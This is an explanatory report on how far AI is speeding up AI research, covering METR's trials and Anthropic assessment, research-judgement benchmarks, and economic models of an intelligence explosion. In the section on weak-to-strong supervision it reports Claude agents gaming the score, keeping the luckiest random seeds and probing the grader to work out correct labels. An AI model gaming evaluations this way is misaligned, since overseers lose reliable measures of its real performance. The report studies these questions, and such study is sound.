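METR began a new trial in August 2025, with more developers and the latest tools, but concluded that its data were unreliable. Developers had become reluctant to submit tasks that they might have to do without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. If AI does half of a developer's tasks in a tenth of the time and doesn't help with the rest, a trial that includes only the rest will find no benefit. The trial therefore probably underestimated how much AI helped, and METR couldn't tell by how much.

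It might still work to ask people how much of their salary they would give up for a month to keep their AI tools, then remove the tools from some of them, so that they have a reason to answer carefully. METR suggests this experiment as a follow-up to its survey, in which the median respondent claimed they would give up 29%. Better-worded survey questions would also help. METR (2026) found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence, partly because the sample was too small and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic also counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on other evidence, METR still agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research.

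### From faster researchers to faster progress

Even an accurate figure for researcher uplift would overstate how much faster AI improves, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Redwood Research uses a rough rule for this:

$$\text{speed of research}=(\text{labour})^{0.55}\times(\text{experiment compute})^{0.45}$$

Under Redwood's rule, if labour becomes 2.83 times as productive and experiment compute stays the same, research goes $2.83^{0.55}$, or about 1.77, times as fast. For research to go twice as fast, labour would have to become about 3.5 times as productive. Kwa suggests that this difference between labour productivity and research speed explains most of the gap between his estimate and Anthropic's. In April Anthropic wrote that the acceleration was "well short" of a doubling in the overall pace of its progress, and was concentrated in engineering rather than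 research judgement.

Redwood adds a step that Kwa leaves out. It attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to research and a third to larger training runs, which don't get larger when researchers work faster. This lowers Kwa's 1.77 to about 1.5 for AI progress as a whole. Anthropic's fourfold figure would give about 1.75, and doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of about 5.3. Anthropic thought doubling it would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, or about 40, which Redwood finds very hard to believe.

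These weights are educated guesses. Redwood considers a weight for labour of 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible. With an uplift of 2.83, research would be 1.4 times as fast at the lower weight and 2.1 times as fast at the higher one. Measuring progress directly would be a better way to see whether it has sped up.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR tried to estimate how much AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equal to about two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and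 Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations.

METR saw scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests for data. Even so, METR saw more than it had expected to.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. For an unreleased model, METR used the date when most Anthropic employees could start using it.

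Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the lowest would mean hardly any acceleration. Most of the METR staff involved settled on about 2, but they wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Their estimate covers only well-specified tasks. In METR's tests, models were weaker at work that requires judgement, so progress there may have sped up less.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Anthropic redacted the reasons for this guess, as Cotra points out, along with a wide range of other evidence that progress had sped up. METR did publish a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR is implying that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. He may be right, but METR also writes that much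 of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

Anthropic had privately reached a similar estimate by August. In its public risk report that month, it said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. When METR reviewed the report, it calculated from one of Anthropic's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

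The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic crosses it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI research automation is a plausible cause. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had told investors that it might cross it imminently, and in an amended filing on 10 November it said that it had, based on what it expected from future models.

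### What else could explain the acceleration?

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the rise. Compute is the obvious alternative explanation, since more of it usually improves a model even without new ideas. METR accepts that causes other than AI played a larger part when the acceleration began in late 2025. The 80% applies only to what is keeping progress fast now.

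A single unusually good model could also look like a lasting change of pace. Anthropic's best scores had been rising by about 13.6 points a year when Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it. Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model released soon after, scored near the old trend. Anyone looking only at public models could reasonably have concluded that there had been one jump and no change in the underlying rate. The unreleased models make that explanation much less likely, as Mowshowitz argues, because they continued the faster trend. Including recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

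New training methods may also have contributed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to reasoning models. People developed those models before AI agents did much research, which shows that progress can speed up without AI doing the research. But the first reasoning models came out in 2024, during METR's baseline period, so they can't easily account for a further doubling after October 2025 unless laboratories only learned to make full use of them later.

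Benchmarks might be misleading. When METR included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell from a factor of 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its acceleration look larger than it was. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, which would make the lower figure a poor guide to Anthropic's real progress. The public evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, and the difference matters because an acceleration of 1.4 would be impressive but well short of a doubling.

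In a more recent challenge, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing power for experiments, as distinct from training the final model. When Tadepalli accounts for this, AI's share of the acceleration drops from 80% to under half.

Under Redwood's rule, if experiment compute grows by the same factor as labour, the two weights add up to one, so an uplift of 2 is enough to double the speed of research. Without the extra compute, doubling it would take an uplift of 3.5. How much of the speedup to credit to AI depends partly on how we count. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made its researchers faster, AI caused the purchase, but the chips also contributed to the speedup. Tadepalli's argument depends on how much Anthropic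 expanded its experiments, and an incentive to expand them is only indirect evidence of that.

### What a doubling implies about researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence, estimates a factor of about 4 to 9. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as on methods, so doubling the pace of progress requires methods to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally in finding better methods, the speedup for researchers has to be the square of that number.

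Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the new pace takes more uplift than reaching it. Cotra therefore estimates an uplift of about 10x, with a lot of uncertainty. At that level, it would be as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passed for everyone else. Anthropic's staff have informally reported about 12x, which is surprisingly close, although METR's trial is a reason not to rely on such reports.

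These numbers are well above most forecasts and earlier estimates. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, whose rule Redwood's post describes, had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times for Claude Opus 5.5.

Redwood's weights allow a rough check on Cotra's figure. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast, which requires a researcher uplift of about 4.2. The same calculation gives an uplift of about 1.7 if progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before, and about 9 if it is three times as fast. Given METR's uncertainty about the pace of progress, AI could therefore be anything from a useful set of tools to something close to Cotra's time warp. Kwa's estimate of 2.5, derived from code written in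 the spring, is within this range. If Anthropic expanded its experiments in step with its researchers' productivity, an uplift of about 2.2 would be enough to make progress 1.8 times as fast.

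## Is research judgement a lasting human advantage?

If AI makes researchers several times as productive, they spend more of their time on the work AI does least well. Anthropic lists this work as choosing which problems matter, deciding which results to trust, and recognising a dead end. The best argument that people will stay better than AI at this work is about how anyone learns to do it.

Reinforcement learning suits coding because a model can attempt the same problem 64 times in an afternoon. A research project may take six months and produce one result, so eight attempts would require eight such projects. The result is also ambiguous, because a bug can make a good idea fail and extra computing can make a poor one succeed. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) adds that researchers have to choose a direction before they have any reliable short-term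 objective to judge it by. A model also cannot learn good judgement just by reading papers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues point out in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that researchers mostly publish what worked and leave out the promising ideas that failed.

Anthropic has two replies besides its argument that most progress is incremental. The first is that if setting direction is only a few per cent of the work and Claude does the rest, each person can steer far more research than before. That may be true, but on this account people are still necessary. The second is that judgement may be another skill that models fail at for a while and then learn, as they did with explaining why a joke is funny.

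Slow feedback limits human researchers as well as AI. A researcher who finishes three projects a year sees about 90 results in a thirty-year career. A laboratory with thousands of AI agents can collect far more, at least from small experiments, and the agents log their failures automatically. Wen and colleagues suggest training future agents on those logs.

Training can improve some of this judgement. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) tested whether an 8-billion-parameter model could predict which of two ideas would do better on a benchmark. Fine-tuning on past results raised its accuracy from 20% to 77%. Guessing would get about 50%, so before fine-tuning, the model must have had some problem besides poor judgement, such as answering in the wrong format. The 27 points above guessing are therefore a better measure of what it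 learned than the full 57-point rise.

### Would Claude have taken the same detour?

Anthropic tested this kind of judgement on its own researchers' work. It took Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which someone was investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found a moment in each session when the researcher went in an unhelpful direction, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better.

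Over 129 such moments, the best model of November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, beat the human choice 51% of the time. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time.

This doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when they had chosen badly. Suppose two equally good researchers each choose well 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If we look only at the first one's mistakes, the second will have chosen well in 70% of those cases and will seem much better. The reverse happens if we look only at the second one's mistakes.

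As a check, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong. The models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview wins 64% of the time at detours and 20% everywhere else, it would win half the time overall only if detours made up about 68% of all moments, which seems high.

The judge also knew where the researcher's step had led but had to guess where Claude's would have led, which may favour advice that merely sounds sensible. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number because both models were tested on the same moments. That is about 17 extra wins, probably too many to be luck. But these were all small decisions within a problem a person had already chosen.

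### Getting more from each experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares people and models more fairly by giving them the same starting point. Human experts and models describe experiments in words and interpret the results. The same coding agent carries out the experiments for everyone, so nobody can win by being a better programmer. The eight tasks cover areas such as fine-tuning and choosing pretraining data, and each attempt gets 40 hours on one high-end chip.

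The team recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. A model's compute multiplier measures how efficiently it uses experiments. If the best human attempt took 40 hours to reach a score and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months. Their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, so recent models have improved mainly by reaching good results sooner.

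A model also classified 540 of the submissions by originality. None contained a component that was new to the literature, but none of the experts' submissions did either, so this result doesn't show a human advantage. The experts tuned a known recipe in 20% of their submissions, combined known components in 72% and modified a known component in 8%. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent a method.

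People were still better at deciding which results to trust. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. This weakness probably won't last, because a person could add the habit to an agent's instructions in one sentence.

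It may matter more that every task came with a clear score. When the team hid the scoring rule on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance, and the experts had always worked with the score. Both models tested this way built their own evaluations in almost every run, though the older model's evaluations often predicted the real score poorly.

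### Guessing the result in advance

A researcher who can foresee a result doesn't need to run the experiment. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this. Models proposed 288 changes to programs for eight small machine-learning competitions. Half were meant to improve the score, and half were meant to look reasonable but make it worse. After running the changes, the team asked five models to predict the results.

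Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It got the direction of the change right 82% of the time, and its predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.49, meaning that they accounted for about half of the variation in the results. Under a simple statistical model, picking the idea it ranks highest yields on average

$$\sqrt{R^2}=\sqrt{0.49}=0.7$$

of the gain from the best idea available, measured from the average idea. That makes it a useful filter but a poor substitute for running the experiment.

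All five models underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2. In one case, GPT-6 Astra proposed a change that it expected to harm a program for recognising dog breeds. Opus 5.5 also predicted a lot of harm, but the score improved by one standard deviation. Underestimating large effects could be a serious weakness in research, where a few large effects may matter more than many small ones.

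Bansal and colleagues didn't test people on the same predictions. In an older study, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), 25 experts tried to pick the better idea in 45 difficult pairs from language research. Groups of five experts spent over 45 minutes in total on each prediction and were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with a tool for finding papers was right 64.4% of the time. The difference is only seven pairs, so it is weak evidence that the model was better. But the experts' score suggests that even good researchers find it hard to tell from a description whether an idea will work. Much of what looks like good taste in choosing ideas may be the ability to notice quickly when one isn't working.

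### Five days on an open problem

Wen and colleagues, a team at Anthropic, gave agents a real open problem in AI safety, which is whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. It matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the experiment, a small model labels examples, with some mistakes, and a larger model learns from the labels. The score is the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovers:

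$$\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak teacher}}$$

The ceiling is the larger model's score when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a model that recovers 23% of the gap scores 64.6%, and one that recovers 97% scores 79.4%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23%. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then recovered 97% in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and costing about $18,000.

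The agents designed all their own experiments. People chose the problem, built the datasets and the scoring method, and gave each agent a different, rather vague direction to start from. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches and ended with a lower score, much as the post-training agents stuck to similar strategies. The directions helped, but it isn't clear that they had to be well chosen. Wen and colleagues think it is debatable whether research needs taste or just diversity, which a program could supply by assigning different approaches at random.

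The agents could submit as many answers as they liked, which makes the 97% less impressive. Some tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest. Others changed one answer at a time to see whether the score rose, which let them work out the correct labels. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks.

The best method also worked on new mathematics and coding data, but another method that had done well earlier failed on coding. The team then tried a third method, which had recovered 78% of the gap, in the system Anthropic uses to train its real models. It improved Claude Sonnet 4's score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they hadn't adapted the method well enough.

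A follow-up Anthropic published in August 2026 was closer to real use. Agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. In one trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

Claude also outscored 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to propose methods. The researchers couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results, so the comparison mainly shows how much repeated attempts help. The agents mostly refined known methods, and 98% of their proposals on flattery used the same published technique. People again chose the problems and the tests. Wen and colleagues expect designing evaluations to become the bottleneck in safety research, and METR's tests suggest that models are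 still bad at it.

### Original ideas in mathematics

The AI research experiments produced few ideas that would surprise an expert. A much better example of a surprising idea comes from computer science in autumn 2026, and concerns a problem called 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether $n$ yes-or-no variables can be set so that they satisfy every condition on a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every combination takes $2^n$ attempts. Faster methods exist, but the exponential time hypothesis of 1999 held that the time any method needs must still grow exponentially with $n$.

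In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a refutation. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) gives the running time of Anthropic's method as

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

$\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so the exponent eventually falls below any fixed share of $n$. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with no human intervention, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report on Anthropic's paper, *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026).

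The method has no practical use. The crossover paper estimates that no algorithm of this type gains anything below about $2^{6000}$ variables, vastly more than there are atoms in the visible universe. But the idea was certainly original. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) reports that hundreds if not thousands of published results relied on the hypothesis. The model therefore wasn't just proving what other researchers were about to prove.

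*An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that a simpler refutation appeared about a month later. An easier route had therefore existed for 27 years. Experts may have missed it because they believed the hypothesis and spent their time elsewhere. If so, their judgement about what was worth trying kept them from finding it.

People contributed little expertise to some other discoveries of 2026. In August, Anthropic described how Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, then an unsolved problem about prime numbers. Claude's first 650 ideas failed. Sumner told it to try again, and it worked for a day and a half with about 60 subagents and found a new lower bound related to the problem, though not a proof.

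In a cryptography project that Willison (2026) describes, Claude Mythos Preview worked for 60 hours at an estimated cost of $100,000. People mainly encouraged it to keep going and find something worth publishing. Refusing to settle for easy results is a form of judgement, but it doesn't require expertise in mathematics.

The same approach may not work as well in AI research as it does in mathematics. Claude's 650 failures were acceptable because they cost little more than tokens and because a proof can be checked once it exists, so the model didn't need to know in advance which idea was promising. Willison notes that when OpenAI announced solutions to ten old problems, each for under $2,000, it didn't report how many other problems the model had failed to solve. That number matters for estimating the model's success rate, but it doesn't affect whether a proof is correct. In AI research, a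 training method that comes out ahead after hundreds of attempts may have done so by chance.

Some AI research, such as making training code faster, is close to mathematics in this respect because a program can check the result. Small training experiments are fairly close too. Karpathy's agent could run hundreds of trials because each took five minutes. If each had taken a week, 700 trials in a row would have lasted more than 13 years, and a researcher who could rule out half of them in advance would have saved more than six years. Deciding what a model should be good at is even less like mathematics, because no experiment can prove the answer.

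### Who picks the better problem?

TasteVal doesn't cover the choice of problem, and a right answer is hard to define in tests that do. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares research that AI agents propose with the papers that researchers went on to publish. A proposal that matches no later paper may still be a good idea that people overlooked, so experts also rated the work without knowing who had produced it. They judged the unmatched AI proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed than the unmatched human papers. This is some evidence that people choose better, although published papers have an unfair advantage because somebody has already shown that the project can be finished.

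*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* gave eight models the context of a research project and several directions it could take next. The models often preferred a direction that the project's authors hadn't recommended, and many of these preferences were stable. The models may have poor judgement, or authors may recommend whatever suits their own skills and equipment. But some choices changed with the order of the options, which is hard to explain as a difference in taste.

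A laboratory could test research judgement more directly by giving a group of researchers and a group of agents equal computing budgets, letting each group choose its own projects, and having outsiders judge the results a year later. The test would be slow and expensive, and the outsiders would need good judgement themselves.

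## Would research without humans run short of computing power or ideas?

People still seem to be better than AI systems at choosing research problems. If AI systems learned to do this and all the other work of AI research, every improvement in AI software would also improve the systems looking for the next one. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, along with the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, think this could trigger an intelligence explosion, in which progress becomes drastically faster. Sceptics expect the process to run short of good ideas, or of chips to test them on.

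### More researchers, harder ideas

Economists usually study this with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe innovation in general. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. Let $A$ be software efficiency, so that when $A$ doubles, a laboratory needs half as much computing to train a model of the same ability. If $L$ is the amount of research labour, $A$ grows at a rate proportional to

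$$L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If it is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.41 times as fast, perhaps because some duplicate one another's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 0.4, the same researchers make progress 24% more slowly each time efficiency doubles.

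While people do the research, $L$ grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. Once AI does it, more efficient software lets the same chips run more researchers, or better ones. In the simplest version of the model, $L$ grows in proportion to $A$, so the growth rate is proportional to

$$A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

Each doubling of efficiency then takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. With $\lambda=0.5$, this ratio is about 0.93 when $\beta=0.4$, so progress keeps speeding up. When $\beta=0.6$, it is about 1.07, so progress slows down even though the AI researchers keep getting better.

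It would take a while to notice which case we were in. If the first doubling takes four months, the third takes 3.5 months in the first case and 4.6 in the second. A thousandfold gain takes about 30 months in the first case and 56 in the second. The gap becomes much larger after that, because the doublings in the first case get so short that infinitely many of them fit into five years.

AI progress can't literally become infinitely fast. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that the time for each round of AI improving AI would have to shrink towards zero. If doubling the software's efficiency can never take less than a month, for example because each new model has to finish training before it can help with the next, the acceleration stops after 20 doublings. By then the software would be a million times as efficient, so this limit isn't very reassuring.

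Progress could also be very fast without accelerating. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* notes that only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* expects a large initial jump in speed, before any further acceleration. With $\lambda=0.5$, a thousand times as much labour makes progress about 32 times as fast. In the second case the pace would then start to fall, but it would take about 50 doublings to return to its original level, and software would probably reach some physical limit before that.

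### Threefold a year, or tenfold?

The loop speeds up if $\lambda/\beta$ is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues show that during steady progress, this ratio equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which includes people and computing. They assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year, which makes the ratio 1.

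The estimate that efficiency improves threefold a year comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covered only pretraining. In December 2025, Ho and different colleagues estimated about sixfold in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Ho's best guess for all training, given in his account of software progress for Epoch AI, is tenfold. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) gave an earlier guess of 4.5-fold. MIT FutureTech's experiments imply a lower figure of about 2.2-fold, and the training time needed to match GPT-2 has fallen by a factor of 700 since 2019, or about 2.5-fold a year.

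| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | $\lambda/\beta$ if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| MIT FutureTech, pretraining | 2.2 times | 0.7 |
| Training time to match GPT-2 | 2.5 times | 0.9 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024, pretraining | 3 times | 1.0 |
| Redwood Research, 2025 | 4.5 times | 1.4 |
| Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | 6 times | 1.6 |
| Epoch AI, all training | 10 times | 2.1 |

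This table implies either an explosion or a fizzle, depending on which row you choose. The rows are also much less certain than they look. The interval for the sixfold estimate runs from 2 to 50, which would put $\lambda/\beta$ anywhere from 0.6 to 3.6.

Ho says this is because laboratories often don't disclose how much computing they used, and benchmarks become too easy before anyone can follow a long trend on them. One common method compares models of similar ability to see how quickly the computing used for them falls. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, a model from the company xAI, and performed about as well with a fifth of the computing. At that pace, the improvement over a year would be $5^{12}$, or 244-million-fold. Ho's own statistical model avoids such absurd results, but it falsely assumes that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. A critic has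 calculated that the true rate might be up to nine times slower.

The growth rate of research effort is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the same progress implies a lower ratio.

### A thousand times the researchers on the same chips

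The simple model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which could matter more than either exponent. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

Suppose automation multiplies research labour by 1,000 while the number of chips stays the same. Under Redwood's rule for combining labour and experiment compute, research goes about 45 times as fast. But under this rule, more labour can always partly make up for a shortage of chips. If labour substitutes less easily for compute (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, with the same weights), research can never go more than about 2.2 times as fast, however many agents are added.

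It is hard to tell from today's data which version is right, because the two give similar results when labour only doubles. Research goes 1.46 times as fast in the first version and 1.38 times as fast in the second. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well labour replaces experiment compute at real laboratories, but their results were inconclusive. A randomised trial in which a laboratory gave its teams different amounts of labour and computing would help, though it would be expensive.

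Good researchers can partly make up for a shortage of computing power. More efficient software reduces the computing that many experiments need, and in TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human score with less than half the computing. But small experiments can mislead. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many methods "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other methods look bad at small scale but work at large scale. Training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, and a laboratory that had only small models might have dropped the idea.

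Some methods, such as the Transformer, need scale, which makes training compute a second bottleneck. MIT FutureTech's results, extrapolated to very large training runs, imply a total software gain of over 20,000 times. Most of this comes from just two changes, the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Software may therefore have improved quickly largely because laboratories kept buying chips, which made a few old ideas more valuable every year. In that case, estimates of $\lambda/\beta$ overstate the contribution of research effort.

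Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula for capability, where $T$ is training compute:

$$C=\min(A,T)\times T$$

If $T$ stays at 1,000, raising $A$ from 100 to 1,000 makes the model ten times as capable. Raising $A$ further has no effect until the laboratory gets more chips.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that such methods make an explosion less likely, but thinks the effect is small. Its size depends on how a company measures progress. In his made-up example, a method cuts the computing needed by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and by a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times as large. A comparison across that whole range would credit researchers with a lot of progress that came from chips. But Davidson guesses that companies compare their methods every few months. If training runs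 grow fourfold a year, they grow only 1.4-fold in three months, which would raise the method's benefit by about 4%. This answers the claim that past estimates are inflated well, but it is less helpful if training compute stops growing, because a future method as important as the Transformer might then go unnoticed.

Recent evidence from Anthropic makes the training bottleneck look weaker. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability. He says that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used under 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training, less than outsiders had typically estimated, though the strongest models may have used more. If models improved this much without enormous training runs, the main reason can't be that old ideas gain value with scale. Kaplan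 also calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with the low training figures if laboratories need chips mainly to discover better methods, and less to train the final model.

Before Kaplan's statement, Ho concluded that an explosion was less likely than he had thought, though he didn't think the bottlenecks were strong enough to rule one out. He estimated about a 15% chance that automated research would improve software 100,000-fold in a year.

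### Is the loop strong enough?

In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) argues that even full automation of AI research wouldn't lead to runaway progress, because the feedback loop of AI improving AI would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong just to sustain itself. He accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself, and he expects progress to be extremely fast by the standards of almost any other technology.

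*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarizes Naam's reasons. According to Naam, OpenAI's data show agents automating only short pieces of research, and there was no sign yet that progress had accelerated. Naam also argues that each gain in AI ability should speed up research by less than the last, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more computing and money.

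The last of these is less convincing now, since METR reported in November that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. The first is good evidence that full automation hasn't arrived, but we can't infer from it what would happen after it does.

Naam's point about resources looks much stronger. Josh You finds in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. Three more years of fourfold growth would bring that to about $2.6 trillion a year. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, two economists whose work Smith describes, find that each unit of AI progress has become more expensive, even as progress has sped up. An AI workforce might therefore take over research just as growth in the supply of chips slows.

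The simple model of the loop assumes that doubling software efficiency also doubles the effective amount of research. Cunningham and colleagues test this assumption with the Epoch Capabilities Index. In past data, doubling efficiency corresponds to a gain of about 4.5 points on the index. If $\lambda/\beta$ is 1, each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15% for the loop to sustain itself.

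Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. If AI quadrupled researchers' productivity over that period, as Anthropic's staff survey suggested, each point raised productivity by about 9%. On that estimate, the loop has a little over half the strength it needs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the loop may be weaker than this, but they also think the loop is getting stronger.

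But this comparison assumes the threefold rate of software progress. With the sixfold estimate, the threshold falls to about 9% per point, almost exactly the value calculated for the recent past. With the tenfold guess, the loop would already be strong enough, though that doesn't mean an explosion has begun. The calculation can't yet support a confident answer in either direction.

Another method in the same paper can easily produce a gap as large as Naam's. Older data suggest that a one-point improvement in the model is worth as much as running 16% to 35% more copies of it. If running AI agents accounts for a tenth of research spending, each point raises research effort by only 1.5% to 3%, which is a tenth to a fifth of what is needed. But a laboratory without human researchers would spend a much larger share of its budget on running agents. At half the budget, each point would add 7.5%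 to 15%, which is just enough at the top of the range. Full automation would therefore probably strengthen the loop considerably, and data from laboratories that still rely on people could understate how strong it would be.

Naam says that he could be wrong and that better data are needed, which seems right. Two of the economists behind the model, on the other side of the debate, express similar uncertainty in a note for METR (2026). They list shortages of data, training compute and experiments among the things that could stop an acceleration, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

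Progress may also come in short bursts. Cunningham and colleagues point out that some parts of AI software have limited room for improvement. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, even a perfect optimiser can only double its speed. Agents could make improvements like this quickly and then slow down. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts a similar pattern on a larger scale, with more repetition and waste as laboratories add agents and computing. This repetition and waste corresponds to a low $\lambda$ in the model.

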